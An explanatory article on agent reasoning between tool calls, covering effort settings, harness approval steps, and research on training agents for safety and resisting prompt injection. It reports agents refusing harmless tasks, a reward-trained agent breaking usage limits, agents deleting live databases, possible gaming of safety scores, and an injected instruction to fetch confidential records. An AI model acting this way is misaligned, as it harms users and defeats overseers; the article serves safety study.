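This distinction helps explain the "between_tools" setting on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It is the model's lowest thinking setting and the closest it comes to turning thinking off, although the name could suggest an agent that skips the initial planning but thinks carefully after each tool result. Anthropic mentions only progress updates as remaining between tool calls, and if the request includes no tools, the response contains only text. The API accepts the setting only at "high" effort or below. A developer who wants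 the model to reason about tool results should leave adaptive thinking on and adjust the effort instead.

OpenAI separates the two kinds of text more clearly. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a note to the user before a tool call is an ordinary message that the developer's software can label "commentary", and the completed reply is labeled "final_answer". The reasoning stays in its own items. If the harness drops the labels when it resends the conversation, the model can treat an earlier note as the final answer and stop too soon.

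### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read all of its reasoning, because the model generates it there as text. OpenAI's data format has one field for encrypted reasoning and another for clear text from gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Both fields belong to the "reasoning item" in a specification quoted on OpenAI's developer forum, in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*.

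A developer with access to the reasoning text can see what the model considered between a tool result and the next call. In the Olympic example, that might have explained why the model searched for the wrong cities. Researchers can also remove or rewrite parts of the reasoning and measure how the agent's behavior changes, as MiniMax did when it tested its model with earlier thinking removed. Outsiders can't edit the reasoning of Claude or OpenAI's closed models in this way.

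The same openness means there is no signature to verify, so the harness can put any text where the model's reasoning belongs, by accident or on purpose, and the model will continue from it. Even the complete text may leave out part of the computation behind a tool call, as the experiments with rows of dots suggest.

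## Which actions gain a chance for caution, and which do not

A model without interleaved thinking still reads every tool result before it acts. In the revenue example, both versions of the agent had the figures 7500 and 5200 in context when they wrote their answers. Interleaved thinking lets the model do more computation on the same information by working through a result in writing before acting on it.

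This limits which mistakes thinking can prevent. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database that a payroll program still uses. If an earlier tool result mentions the payroll program, thinking gives the model a better chance of recognizing that the deletion would break it. If nothing in the context mentions the program, the model could think at length and still delete the database. Thinking would then help only if it led the model to check what uses the database first.

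### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A user tells an agent to delete old test databases that have no backups. Deleting a dead database, meaning one that nobody uses any more, has a value of 100. Deleting a live one has a value of -10,000, and 2% of the databases are live. The agent can read a usage log that flags 90% of the live databases and 5% of the dead ones.

Out of 1,000 databases, 980 are dead and 20 are live. The log flags 49 of the dead ones and 18 of the live ones. The table compares four ways the agent could behave:

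| Behavior | Dead databases deleted | Live databases deleted | Average value per database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | 980 | 20 | (98,000 − 200,000) / 1,000 = −102 |
| Never delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every flagged database | 931 | 2 | (93,100 − 20,000) / 1,000 = +73.1 |
| Notice only half the flags | 955.5 | 11 | (95,550 − 110,000) / 1,000 = −14.45 |

In the last two rows, the agent has read the same log, so the difference of about 88 per database comes entirely from how it uses the log. If the agent notices a share f of the flags, the average value is −102 + 175.1f, so it has to notice more than 58% of them to do better than an agent that never deletes anything. An agent that misses half the flags does worse.

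Noticing a flag isn't enough either, because most flags are false alarms (49 of the 67 flagged databases are dead). A model could correctly conclude that a flagged database is probably dead and still be wrong to delete it. With these values, deleting a database is worthwhile only if its chance of being live is below 100/10,100, or about 1%. That chance is 0.2% for an unflagged database but 27% for a flagged one, so deleting a flagged database loses about 2,600 on average. Getting from the flag to the decision not to delete takes several steps that build on each other, and written reasoning gives the model room to work through them.

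The model could also decide to investigate the flagged databases before keeping or deleting them. If it always got the right answer, it would delete the 49 dead ones too, and the average value would rise to 78. It would still delete the two live databases that the log missed, because more thinking about the log would not reveal them.

How often a real model misses such signs depends on how the log presents them. If the log prints "IN USE" next to a database's name, a model will probably notice without any extra thinking. It is more likely to miss the sign if the log lists connections by ID number and the model has to match them against a separate list of databases. Thinking can also lead a model to dismiss a real warning.

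### Rules that a plan can set in advance

In its up-front thinking, the model can prepare for some tool results by writing a conditional rule such as "stop if the log shows recent writes". If the harness returns the thinking block with each tool result, the rule is still in context when the log comes back, and applying it takes only a simple comparison. If every flag in the example means recent writes, an agent that follows this rule gets the same 73.1 as one that thinks carefully after reading the log.

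A developer can put the same rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, so that it applies even if the model never thinks. OpenAI's related advice for agentic work is that developers should define what counts as finished and how the model should verify its work.

Tool results can contain a prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent follow instructions its user did not give. A rule the model wrote before reading any tool results can't have come from such text, which is an advantage over a decision made later. The text might still cause the model to ignore the rule.

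Conditional rules fail when nobody anticipated the result. Suppose the log shows no writes for a month, but its last line records that logging stopped a month ago because the disk was full. An agent following the rule to stop if there are recent writes would go ahead with the deletion. It would also go ahead if the payroll program only reads from the database. A model that can think after seeing the log has a chance to consider whether the absence of writes really means the database is unused.

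Listing every possibility in advance soon becomes impractical. If an agent makes three lookups and each can turn out in four ways, there are 64 combinations to plan for. A model that thinks after each lookup has to deal with only the three results it gets. A broader rule, such as "stop if there is any sign that the database is in use", would cover all 64 combinations, but the model would still have to think after seeing the results to apply it. For example, it would have to decide whether a log that stopped a month ago is such a sign.

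### Steps without a pause

The model takes some harmful actions without a chance to think after receiving the relevant tool result. At other steps, it has that chance but doesn't use it.

One gap appears when the model issues several calls together after a single thought. In an example from Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, Claude thinks once and then requests two files, auth.py and tokens.py, in the same response. This is harmless because it is only reading. If the model requests the usage log and a deletion together, however, the log arrives too late:

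```
Separate steps:   r1 → read log → result → r2 → delete
Issued together:  r1 → read log + delete → both results → r2
```

Even if the model thought again between writing the two calls, it would have no new result to think about. Issuing calls together saves time, and Anthropic's sample reminder for a harness is "Request independent reads in one turn." The reminder covers only reads that don't depend on each other. A harness that encouraged the model to combine all its calls could remove the pause before a deletion.

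A single call can also contain many actions. If an agent writes a script that deletes 40 databases picked at random from the example, the chance that at least one is live is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The model can't reconsider after the first deletion, because it can't think again until the harness returns a result. The script could include a check, such as skipping any flagged database. The computer will apply this conditional plan every time, but it covers only the problems the model foresaw. It is safer to have one script list the databases it would delete and a second one delete them, so that the model can examine the list in between.

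Lower effort makes this kind of bundling more likely. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls at lower effort and to combine several operations into one call. Lowering effort to save money may therefore reduce both how much the model thinks and how many results it has to think about before it acts.

Developers can remove the pause themselves by forcing a tool call. An API setting lets them require the model to call some tool, or one tool in particular, in its next response. The effect depends on the model:

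- On older Claude models with a fixed thinking budget, Anthropic doesn't allow this combination, and the API returns an error.
- On models with adaptive thinking that accept forced calls, such as Claude Opus 5, the response starts with the tool call and contains no thinking block.
- Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models from version 5.1 onward reject forced calls altogether.

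Forcing a call to a harmless tool can still be useful. A harness could force the agent to read the usage log, then let it think about the result in the next request. Forcing the deletion would remove the chance to think where it matters most. Anthropic suggests letting the model choose the tool and explaining in the prompt when to use each one, so that the model can think before it makes a call.

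Even when nothing removes the pause, the model may skip it, as it can after a tool result at any effort level. *Adaptive thinking*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, which also sells access to Claude, describes "high" as a level at which Claude always thinks. A developer who relied on that description could wrongly assume that the agent had thought about the usage log. Low effort can also affect the checks themselves, since Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check in long agent prompts at "low".

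The model may also think only after it has done harm, when it is too late to prevent the mistake but may still be possible to limit the damage. If the model realises after deleting one database that it was live, it can leave the others alone and tell the user what happened. How much this helps depends on how far the action can be undone. An agent that has cancelled the wrong booking might be able to rebook and lose only a fee, while a payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover.

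### Who can ask for more thinking

With adaptive thinking, the model decides whether to think before it acts. Anthropic says that Claude considers how complex each request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. But a dangerous action can be as simple as a one-line command that deletes a database, and a model that saves its thinking for complicated problems might write that command without thinking. Training could teach a model to think before dangerous actions, but a developer can't assume this from the description of adaptive thinking.

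The system prompt can make thinking more or less likely throughout the conversation. Anthropic's sample text for encouraging it describes the task as requiring multistep reasoning and includes an instruction to think carefully. The sample text for reducing it ends with "When in doubt, respond directly." That wording may suit an assistant that answers simple questions, but a developer should be careful about reusing it for an agent with permission to delete things, because doubt is often a good reason for such an agent to stop and think.

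On recent Claude models, a harness can make a more specific request at a single step by inserting a system message right after a tool result, before Claude's next action. After the usage log arrives, for example, the harness could prompt Claude to work out which databases are still in use before changing anything. Anthropic says Claude gives such a message the developer's authority and follows it over the user's instructions if the two conflict. The harness can't insert the message between a tool call and its result.

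A beta feature also lets the harness limit a reminder to one step. The model sees the reminder when choosing its next action, and the API hides the reminder once the next tool result or user message arrives. The harness can then add a new reminder before each risky stage without filling the context with old copies.

These reminders may work less well on some models. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can ignore a system message placed right after a tool result, because it trained them to resist prompt injections there. It advises developers to put new user input in the same user message as the tool result, but to keep sending the harness's own reminders as system messages. Developers using these models should therefore test whether a reminder to think has any effect.

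### Raising effort before the next action

A harness can't switch thinking on in the middle of an assistant turn, but effort is a separate setting. According to Claude's current documentation, a harness can raise effort between a tool result and the next action in two ways.

The first is to include a higher effort level in the request that returns the tool result. This can force the model to process earlier parts of the conversation again at full price. The second method usually avoids that cost. The harness adds an otherwise empty system message that sets a new effort level. Anthropic says this kind of message can follow any turn, provided it comes after everything the harness has already sent. In the database example, the end of the conversation would look like this:

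```
tool result: usage log
system message: effort = high
next response: Claude chooses what to do about the databases
```

AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* gives a narrower rule, under which the system message must follow a user message or the result of a tool that runs on the provider's servers. The order above also satisfies this rule because Claude's API treats an ordinary tool result as a user message.

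This second method is in beta and works on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models from version 5.1 onward. However, the API rejects effort changes partway through a conversation on Sonnet 5.5 under the "between_tools" setting and on Haiku 5.5 with thinking turned off. Unlike a reminder, an effort change isn't limited to one step, so to use high effort only for the deletion step, the harness has to send another message afterward to lower it.

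The position is less clear for OpenAI's models. On supported models from GPT-6 onward, a harness can change the effort level by adding a "configuration_update" item to the conversation, and the new level lasts until another update replaces it. OpenAI tells developers to add the update between responses and before the next user message, but doesn't say whether it can also go between a tool result and the next action. Effort is also a setting on each request, so a harness should be able to change it in the request that returns a tool result, but it would lose the update's caching benefit.

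NanoGPT's *Change Reasoning Effort Within a Conversation* hints that the update may work there as well. NanoGPT, which passes requests on to other companies' models, accepts an effort update at the end of a request for GPT-6 Astra and supports requests that continue after a tool call. But these are NanoGPT's rules and don't establish what OpenAI's own API allows.

A harness that can raise effort during a task still has to predict when to do so from what has happened so far, because it receives each tool call only after the model has written it. For example, it could raise effort whenever the agent reads a usage log, or when the agent finishes gathering information and starts making changes. Even at higher effort, the model can skip thinking about the result.

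Effort affects more than thinking. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that at higher effort Claude reads more files, verifies more of its work and gets further through a task before checking in with the user. At lower effort, it is more likely to ask the user for context than to use tokens working something out. The extra verification at higher effort should make an agent safer, but checking in less often could make it riskier. If only the user knows that the payroll program depends on a database, an agent that stops to ask may avoid a mistake that a more thorough agent makes.

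### Approval steps in the harness

An approval step doesn't depend on whether the model thought. Before running a deletion, the harness can check the request against a rule or ask a person to approve it, even if the model wrote the call without thinking or the developer forced the call.

Rejecting a call can also give the model a chance to do the reasoning it skipped. It can consider why the call failed and may realise that the database is live, though it could use that reasoning to look for another way to delete it.

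Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built an approval step that judges whether an agent could undo an action. A person first describes each tool that changes something. The description records whether another tool can reverse the change exactly, reverse it under certain conditions or make up for it at some cost, or whether nothing can. When the agent requests a change, the system, also called POLAR, looks for a series of steps that would undo it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The overall score is that of the weakest step:

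φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over every step u in the undo sequence π

If undoing a change takes two steps with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the overall score is 0.6. In the main tests, POLAR blocked any change that scored below 0.80 or had no complete undo sequence, and replaced the agent's message with a fixed refusal. It did not alter the model or its prompts.

Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer service benchmark τ-bench, with six models and three kinds of task. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. On retail tasks, the two strongest lost more than 0.20 points each. These losses show that blocking actions can substantially lower task scores, especially for a model that was already choosing well. The score measures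 whether the agent completed its task, so it doesn't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

In the database example, nothing can undo a deletion because the databases have no backups, so POLAR would block every one. The result would be 0, the same as never deleting. That is better than the −14.45 of an agent that misses half the flags, but worse than the 73.1 an agent could get by using the log well. A person who approves deletions could do better than a blanket block, but only if they also looked at the log.

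A harness can also control when the agent has access to a dangerous tool. Another Anthropic beta feature lets developers declare a tool at the start of a conversation but withhold it from the model until later. The harness could offer the deletion tool only after the agent has read the usage log. The model then couldn't request the log and the deletion together, and would have a chance to think about the log before deleting anything.

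Approval steps share one of the gaps in interleaved thinking, because they also operate on one call at a time. If the agent submits a script that deletes 40 databases, the harness receives a single request, and a simple rule may not detect the deletions. A developer can avoid this by giving the agent a tool that deletes one database per call and no permission to delete them any other way. The model could still issue all 40 calls after a single thought, but the harness could check each one before running it.

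## Training agents to use the pause for safety checks

Interleaved thinking lets a model reason before it deletes something, but what it writes at that point depends largely on its training. Suppose an agent is trained on clearing out old databases and earns a point for each one it deletes. Training will strengthen reasoning that helps it find the next database. The agent earns nothing for considering whether the payroll program still needs a database, unless it loses points for deleting one that is in use. Checking may even lower its score if it takes steps the agent could have used to delete more databases.

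### What a reward for the task teaches

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, trained small models to think before every action while solving mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The models first learned to imitate example trajectories. In some of these, the researchers had deliberately corrupted the code or faked a failure such as a timeout, so that the examples also showed how to recover. (They call their method of making examples MOSAIC. It is not the same thing as Microsoft's MOSAIC, a training method for agent safety.)

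Reinforcement learning followed. At each step of an example, the model received the correct history so far and wrote a thought and an action. Its reward was

r = format × similarity(a, a*)

where format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and similarity measures how closely the text of the action a matches the reference action a*. The thought can say anything. Training strengthens it if the action that follows scores better than the model's other attempts at the same step.

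The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Trained without thinking | Trained with thinking | With thinking, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.2 | 25.8 | 28.6 |
| MATH500 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 84.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 64.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 |

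Thinking helped most on competition mathematics and hardly at all on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The model trained without thinking still wrote short explanations alongside its code, so the comparison is between a little written reasoning and a lot. In one example, the thinking model's first program failed because of a misspelled "import". It used the error message to find and fix the typo, then got the right answer. The other model misread its errors over several steps and got the wrong answer.

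He et al. ran no safety tests, and their reward would be poorly suited to teaching caution. If the reference action were "delete db_17", then "delete db_12" would have a similarity of 0.92 despite deleting the wrong database, while "check db_17" would score only 0.61. The method could teach a model to check first if the reference trajectories did so, but only in the kinds of situations they cover. Because every training step starts from a correct history, the model would also get little practice at noticing its own earlier bad decisions.

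A task reward can also teach a model to break explicit rules in its instructions. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that an agent could complete within the rules but that earned more reward if it broke them. In one, the agent used an outside service to complete computing jobs. Its instructions limited how much of the service it could use, but its reward depended on how much work it completed. When a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict like this, Qwen3.5-4B broke the limit and earned more reward by doing so in 97.9% of attempts after 128 training updates. The extra work was real, so a developer who looked only at output would have seen an agent that was improving.

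Shen then subtracted one point from the reward of any trajectory that contained a violation. Such a penalty makes obeying the rules the best strategy if it exceeds the extra reward from a violation. For example, if the best rule-abiding trajectory earns 0.6 and the best rule-breaking one earns 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 0.3. The model saw no demonstrations of safe behavior or instructions on how to reason about safety, but what it learned carried over to 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence and approval changed along the way. It completed these without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on the task reward alone.

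This works only if software can detect every violation. Shen could arrange that in artificial tasks, but nobody can write such a check for every kind of harm an agent might cause.

### How MOSAIC trains a safety check

Microsoft Research's MOSAIC uses a language model as the judge instead. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, describe a loop in which the agent plans, optionally checks for safety, and then acts or refuses:

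```
plan → [safety check] → tool call → result → plan → ...
                      → refusal (the run ends)
                      → answer  (the run ends)
```

The model has to write a plan at every step. It can then open a separate "safety_thoughts" block to consider matters such as possible harm, sensitive data, changed permissions and whether the action can be undone. After that it may go ahead, revise the plan, ask the user for clarification or refuse.

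The model opens the block by writing the opening tag, as it writes any other text. No rule or extra classifier determines when this happens, and nobody labels the steps that need a check. If trajectories with a check at a certain kind of step tend to get higher rewards than those without one, training makes the model more likely to write the tag there.

The model refuses by calling a tool with its reason as the input, which ends the run and records the reason. Because the model chooses this tool the same way it chooses any other, the training that shapes its tool choices can also make refusals more or less common.

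The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some are harmful, some are harmless, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. For each task, the agent produces four trajectories, and GPT-4o compares every pair, reading the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. A trajectory earns 1 for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie. The full reward is

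R = r_align + r_fmt − p_len

The alignment reward, r_align, is the sum of these comparisons and ranges from 0 to 3. The format reward, r_fmt, ranges from 0 to 2 and depends only on whether the output has the correct layout. The length penalty for a step in which the model writes L tokens is

p_len = max(0, (L − 400) / 400)

so it starts at 400 tokens. A step of 800 tokens loses a full point, as much as the trajectory gains from winning one comparison. Training then strengthens the trajectories that earn more than the average of their group of four.

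#### Why compare pairs

Suppose a user asks an agent to analyze a sales campaign, and a tool result contains a prompt injection telling the agent to fetch a supplier's confidential records. The table shows four invented trajectories. One judge looks at each trajectory alone and accepts any that ends in a refusal, while another compares them in pairs. The figures in brackets are differences from the group's average.

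| Trajectory | Judged alone | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses as soon as the instruction appears | 1 (+0.25) | 3 (+1.5) |
| Opens the supplier's login page, then refuses | 1 (+0.25) | 2 (+0.5) |
| Enters a password, then refuses | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (−0.5) |
| Fetches the records | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−1.5) |

With the first judge, training reinforces entering the password as much as refusing at once. A stricter judge could reject both late refusals, but they would then earn no more than fetching the records. The comparisons rank all four behaviors, so training favors stopping early.

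In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained on pairs refused 87% of harmful tasks, compared with 79% for the model trained on single verdicts. Indirect prompt injections, which arrive in tool results, succeeded 33% of the time against the model trained on pairs and 44% of the time against the other. However, the judge that Agarwal and colleagues used for single verdicts could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate". A judge scoring on a ten-point scale could also distinguish the four trajectories above, and their experiment doesn't show that training on pairs would work better than training on those scores.

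The comparisons also have weaknesses. In one training run, GPT-4o picked whichever trajectory it read first about 60% of the time. Randomizing the order stops this bias from favoring any particular behavior, but it adds noise. The judge also didn't always follow its instruction that agents should not refuse harmless tasks. When a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy, an outright refusal ranked second of four trajectories, behind one that found and read a paper in the available files but ahead of two that answered from memory.

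The instructions also tell the judge to prefer helpful completion in borderline cases. They don't mention irreversible actions or asking the user for confirmation. A request to delete old databases is not clearly harmful, so a judge following these instructions might well prefer an agent that deletes them over one that refuses because it is unsure.

Even with pairs, each trajectory gets a single reward, so a careless last step counts against the sensible ones before it. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring each decision at its own step, but it trains a separate guard model rather than the agent. Guards like this and the one in *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examine each tool call before it runs and leave the agent's own training unchanged.

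### Results by model

Agarwal and colleagues trained three small open models with MOSAIC and tested them on tasks outside the training set. AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones. Agent Security Bench adds indirect prompt injections to ordinary jobs, as well as direct ones, which appear in the user's message. Each cell shows the figure before and after training:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
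|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 0.74 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.43 → 0.19 |
| Direct injections that succeeded | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.29 | 0.19 → 0.28 |
| Indirect injections that succeeded | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.28 → 0.39 |
| Ordinary jobs completed | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.44 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.91 |

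Qwen2.5-7B became clearly safer but slightly less useful. Qwen3-4B-Thinking mainly got better at finishing its work, because it had often got stuck in long reasoning. It also refused harmless tasks more often.

After training, Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, was less safe on every safety measure in the table. It had refused 43% of harmless tasks before training, and that rate fell by more than half, perhaps because the judge favored completion in borderline cases. Agarwal and colleagues describe the training as correcting each model's main weakness. That description is fair for an agent that only handles trusted material, but a developer whose agent reads web pages might prefer the untrained Phi-4.

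Indirect injections are the closest test of thinking between tool calls, because the danger appears only when a tool result arrives. MOSAIC also did least well on them. The success rate fell by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and rose by 11 points for Phi-4.

The results on privacy were better. PrivacyLens tests whether an agent reveals sensitive information while it works. The agent usually can't take back what it reveals. Qwen2.5-7B's leakage rate fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and Phi-4's fell from 0.38 to 0.32, but Phi-4's helpfulness score also fell, from 0.87 to 0.76.

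In the same comparison, Microsoft gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 only the MOSAIC scaffold, meaning the prompt with the safety block and the refusal tool, without MOSAIC training. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07, and GPT-5's from 0.11 to 0.06. Both went from refusing no harmful tasks to refusing more than 90%, but this exaggerates the change because they had no refusal tool before.

The open models seem to have had the scaffold before training, since they were already writing text in safety blocks. Their figures therefore measure the effect of training, while those for GPT-4o and GPT-5 measure the effect of the scaffold. This weakens the claim that MOSAIC-trained open models outperform GPT-4o without a scaffold. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score was already well below GPT-4o's before any MOSAIC training (0.18 against 0.31).

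### How much the safety block contributes

After training, Qwen2.5-7B opened the safety block in 72% of its steps on AgentHarm, Phi-4 in 30.5% and Qwen3-4B-Thinking in 0.1%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still became slightly safer, but the block was not the reason. Agarwal and colleagues attribute its low use of the block to its rigid way of reasoning. The length penalty may also have contributed. Before training, the model wrote 1,172 tokens per step on harmless tasks, which would incur a penalty of 1.93 points, and leaving out the block was an easy way to shorten its output. By the end of training, it wrote 262 tokens per step.

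Phi-4 came closest to using the block selectively. After training, it wrote 81 tokens of safety reasoning per step on harmful tasks and 11 on harmless ones. The 81 tokens were 45% of everything it wrote in those steps, well above the 20% that Agarwal and colleagues give as the upper limit for safety reasoning. Before training, it wrote only 57 tokens of safety reasoning per step on harmful tasks but refused more of them.

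A further experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B without the block but kept the planning step and the refusal tool. The prompt still included an instruction to evaluate safety, and the model sometimes did so in its plan. For example, when it was asked to raise a shop's prices, its plan included a reminder to avoid price gouging, and it then increased the price of bread from $2 to $3.

| Measure | With safety block | Without safety block |
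|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Direct injections that succeeded | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Indirect injections that succeeded | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Indirect injections refused | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary jobs completed | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The block made the model much more likely to refuse harmful requests. Agarwal and colleagues' figures show that indirect injections succeeded less often without it, contrary to their statement that removing it made injections more successful. The model without the block neither obeyed nor refused 48% of the indirect injections, compared with 6% for the model with it. Those 48% include runs in which the model ignored the injected text and carried on with the user's job, which is usually what the user would want, whereas calling the refusal tool abandons the job.

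*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) objects more generally to relying on refusal, because safety often requires limiting how far an action goes rather than blocking it entirely. In the database example, a limit would spare only the flagged databases, whereas refusing the whole request would leave the job undone.

### Training agents to ask first

When an agent is unsure whether a deletion is safe, it can also ask the user. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with a method called RUBAS, whose rewards can favor asking. GPT-5.1 wrote a checklist for each task in advance, with items such as whether the agent called a required tool or passed it safe inputs. Software checks nearly all the items against the whole trajectory, and the reward combines scores for tool use, inputs, the final response and helpfulness.

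Loye and colleagues averaged the failure rates from four safety tests. For Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while the model's accuracy at calling tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The average failure rate for GLM-4.7-Flash fell less, from 37.1% to 28.2%. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the models trained in other ways deleted files immediately, but the RUBAS model identified the risk and asked for confirmation.

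RUBAS also shows that training can remove the thinking altogether. Loye and colleagues were concerned that a model might learn to skip its reasoning as a shortcut to a good safety score, so they subtracted 0.6 from the reward if the reasoning in the final response was empty. The penalty keeps some reasoning in place, but it doesn't require the model to think before each tool call or to consider safety when it does.

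Training an agent on examples of careful behavior may not be enough to make it careful. When Loye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate safe trajectories, its overall failure rate fell, but the success rate of indirect injections rose from 5.5% to 21.9%. With RUBAS, the injection success rate fell to 0.1%. They suggest that models trained by imitation learn surface patterns that don't carry over to unfamiliar threats.

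Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found a similar problem with confirmation. They trained small models that did not think before acting to ask for confirmation before any irreversible call, such as sending an email, in office tasks. In 498 office tasks, Qwen3-4B made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation before training and none afterward. But in 547 online shopping tasks, with tools it had never seen, the number of unconfirmed calls rose from 7 before training to between 24 and 37 afterward, depending on the training data. The prompt contained the same rule about irreversible actions in both settings, so the model seems to have learned to ask before using particular tools instead of learning the rule.

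The shopping figure fell only from 24 to 19 when each tool's description stated whether its effects were destructive and the tools' names were varied during training. Training on pairs of good and bad actions reduced it to 5, but the model's completion rate on the shopping tasks was then 16.6 percentage points lower than that of a comparison model with the same amount of extra training. Kovalenko and Redchych did not test whether thinking before each call would help the model apply the rule to new tools.

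*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains survived the second round. Adding safety later was harder in Shen's experiments, where the penalty only partly removed violations that a model had already learned. A developer therefore has good reason to penalize violations from the start, before the agent learns that they earn reward.

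## Whether thinking between tool calls makes agents safer

Training affects how a model uses the chance to think between tool calls, so the results for MOSAIC and RUBAS don't isolate the effect of that chance. A clean test would use the same model, tasks and number of thinking tokens throughout, and vary only when the model thinks. In the first condition, the model would use all its thinking tokens in r₁, before its first action. In the second, it could spread them over r₁, r₂, r₃ and later steps. Researchers would count harmful actions and completed tasks separately, because an agent that refuses every task takes no harmful actions but also completes nothing.

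None of the evidence below comes from a test like this. Such a test is hard to run on current Claude models because developers can't set a fixed thinking budget or turn off interleaving while leaving thinking on. With Claude Opus 4.5, a researcher could come closer by using the same budget with and without the beta header, although the model may stop well short of its budget. With an open-weight model, a researcher could close the thinking block after the first action.

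The test would also have to be large. If an agent did harm in 2% of runs with up-front thinking and 1% with interleaved thinking, researchers would need about 2,300 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Prompt injection with thinking on and off

Prompt injection is a good test of whether this thinking makes agents safer, because the malicious instructions arrive in a tool result. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares several models with thinking on and off in three settings. In the coding tests, an automated attacker that had practiced on earlier models made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In the computer-use tests, where the agent operates a graphical interface, the attacker practiced directly on the 14 test scenarios and made 200 attempts in each. The browser tests used attacks by professional testers in 129 environments,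 with 10 attempts in each.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards. The figures in brackets are the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting and model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 17.44% (38 of 40) |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.29% (6 of 40) |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.41% (8 of 40) |
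| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 6.21% (9 of 14) |
| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 6.04% (7 of 14) |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.39% (1 of 14) |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 17.8% (60 of 129) |
| Browser, Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 1.01% (7 of 129) |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 4.30% (15 of 129) |

The tables don't label the thinking as interleaved, but it probably was, because these models use adaptive thinking. The models could therefore think about the injected text before acting, but they didn't have to. Turning thinking off also removed the thinking before the first tool call and reduced the total number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of when the models think from the effect of how much they think.

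Attacks succeeded less often with thinking in four of the nine comparisons and more often in the other five. Several of these differences are not meaningful: the two browser figures for Sonnet 5 are 12 and 13 successful attempts out of 1,290, and all the successful attempts on Opus 5 in computer use came from a single scenario.

Thinking made a large difference in three cases. It cut the attack success rate by more than half for Opus 4.8 in coding and for Sonnet 5 in computer use, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser. The scenario counts for Opus 4.8 moved the same way, so a few odd scenarios can't explain why thinking helped that model in one setting and hurt it in another. The difference may come partly from how the attackers prepared. An attacker who practices on a model that thinks will tend to find text that works on models that think, which would make thinking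 look more dangerous than it is against attacks developed elsewhere.

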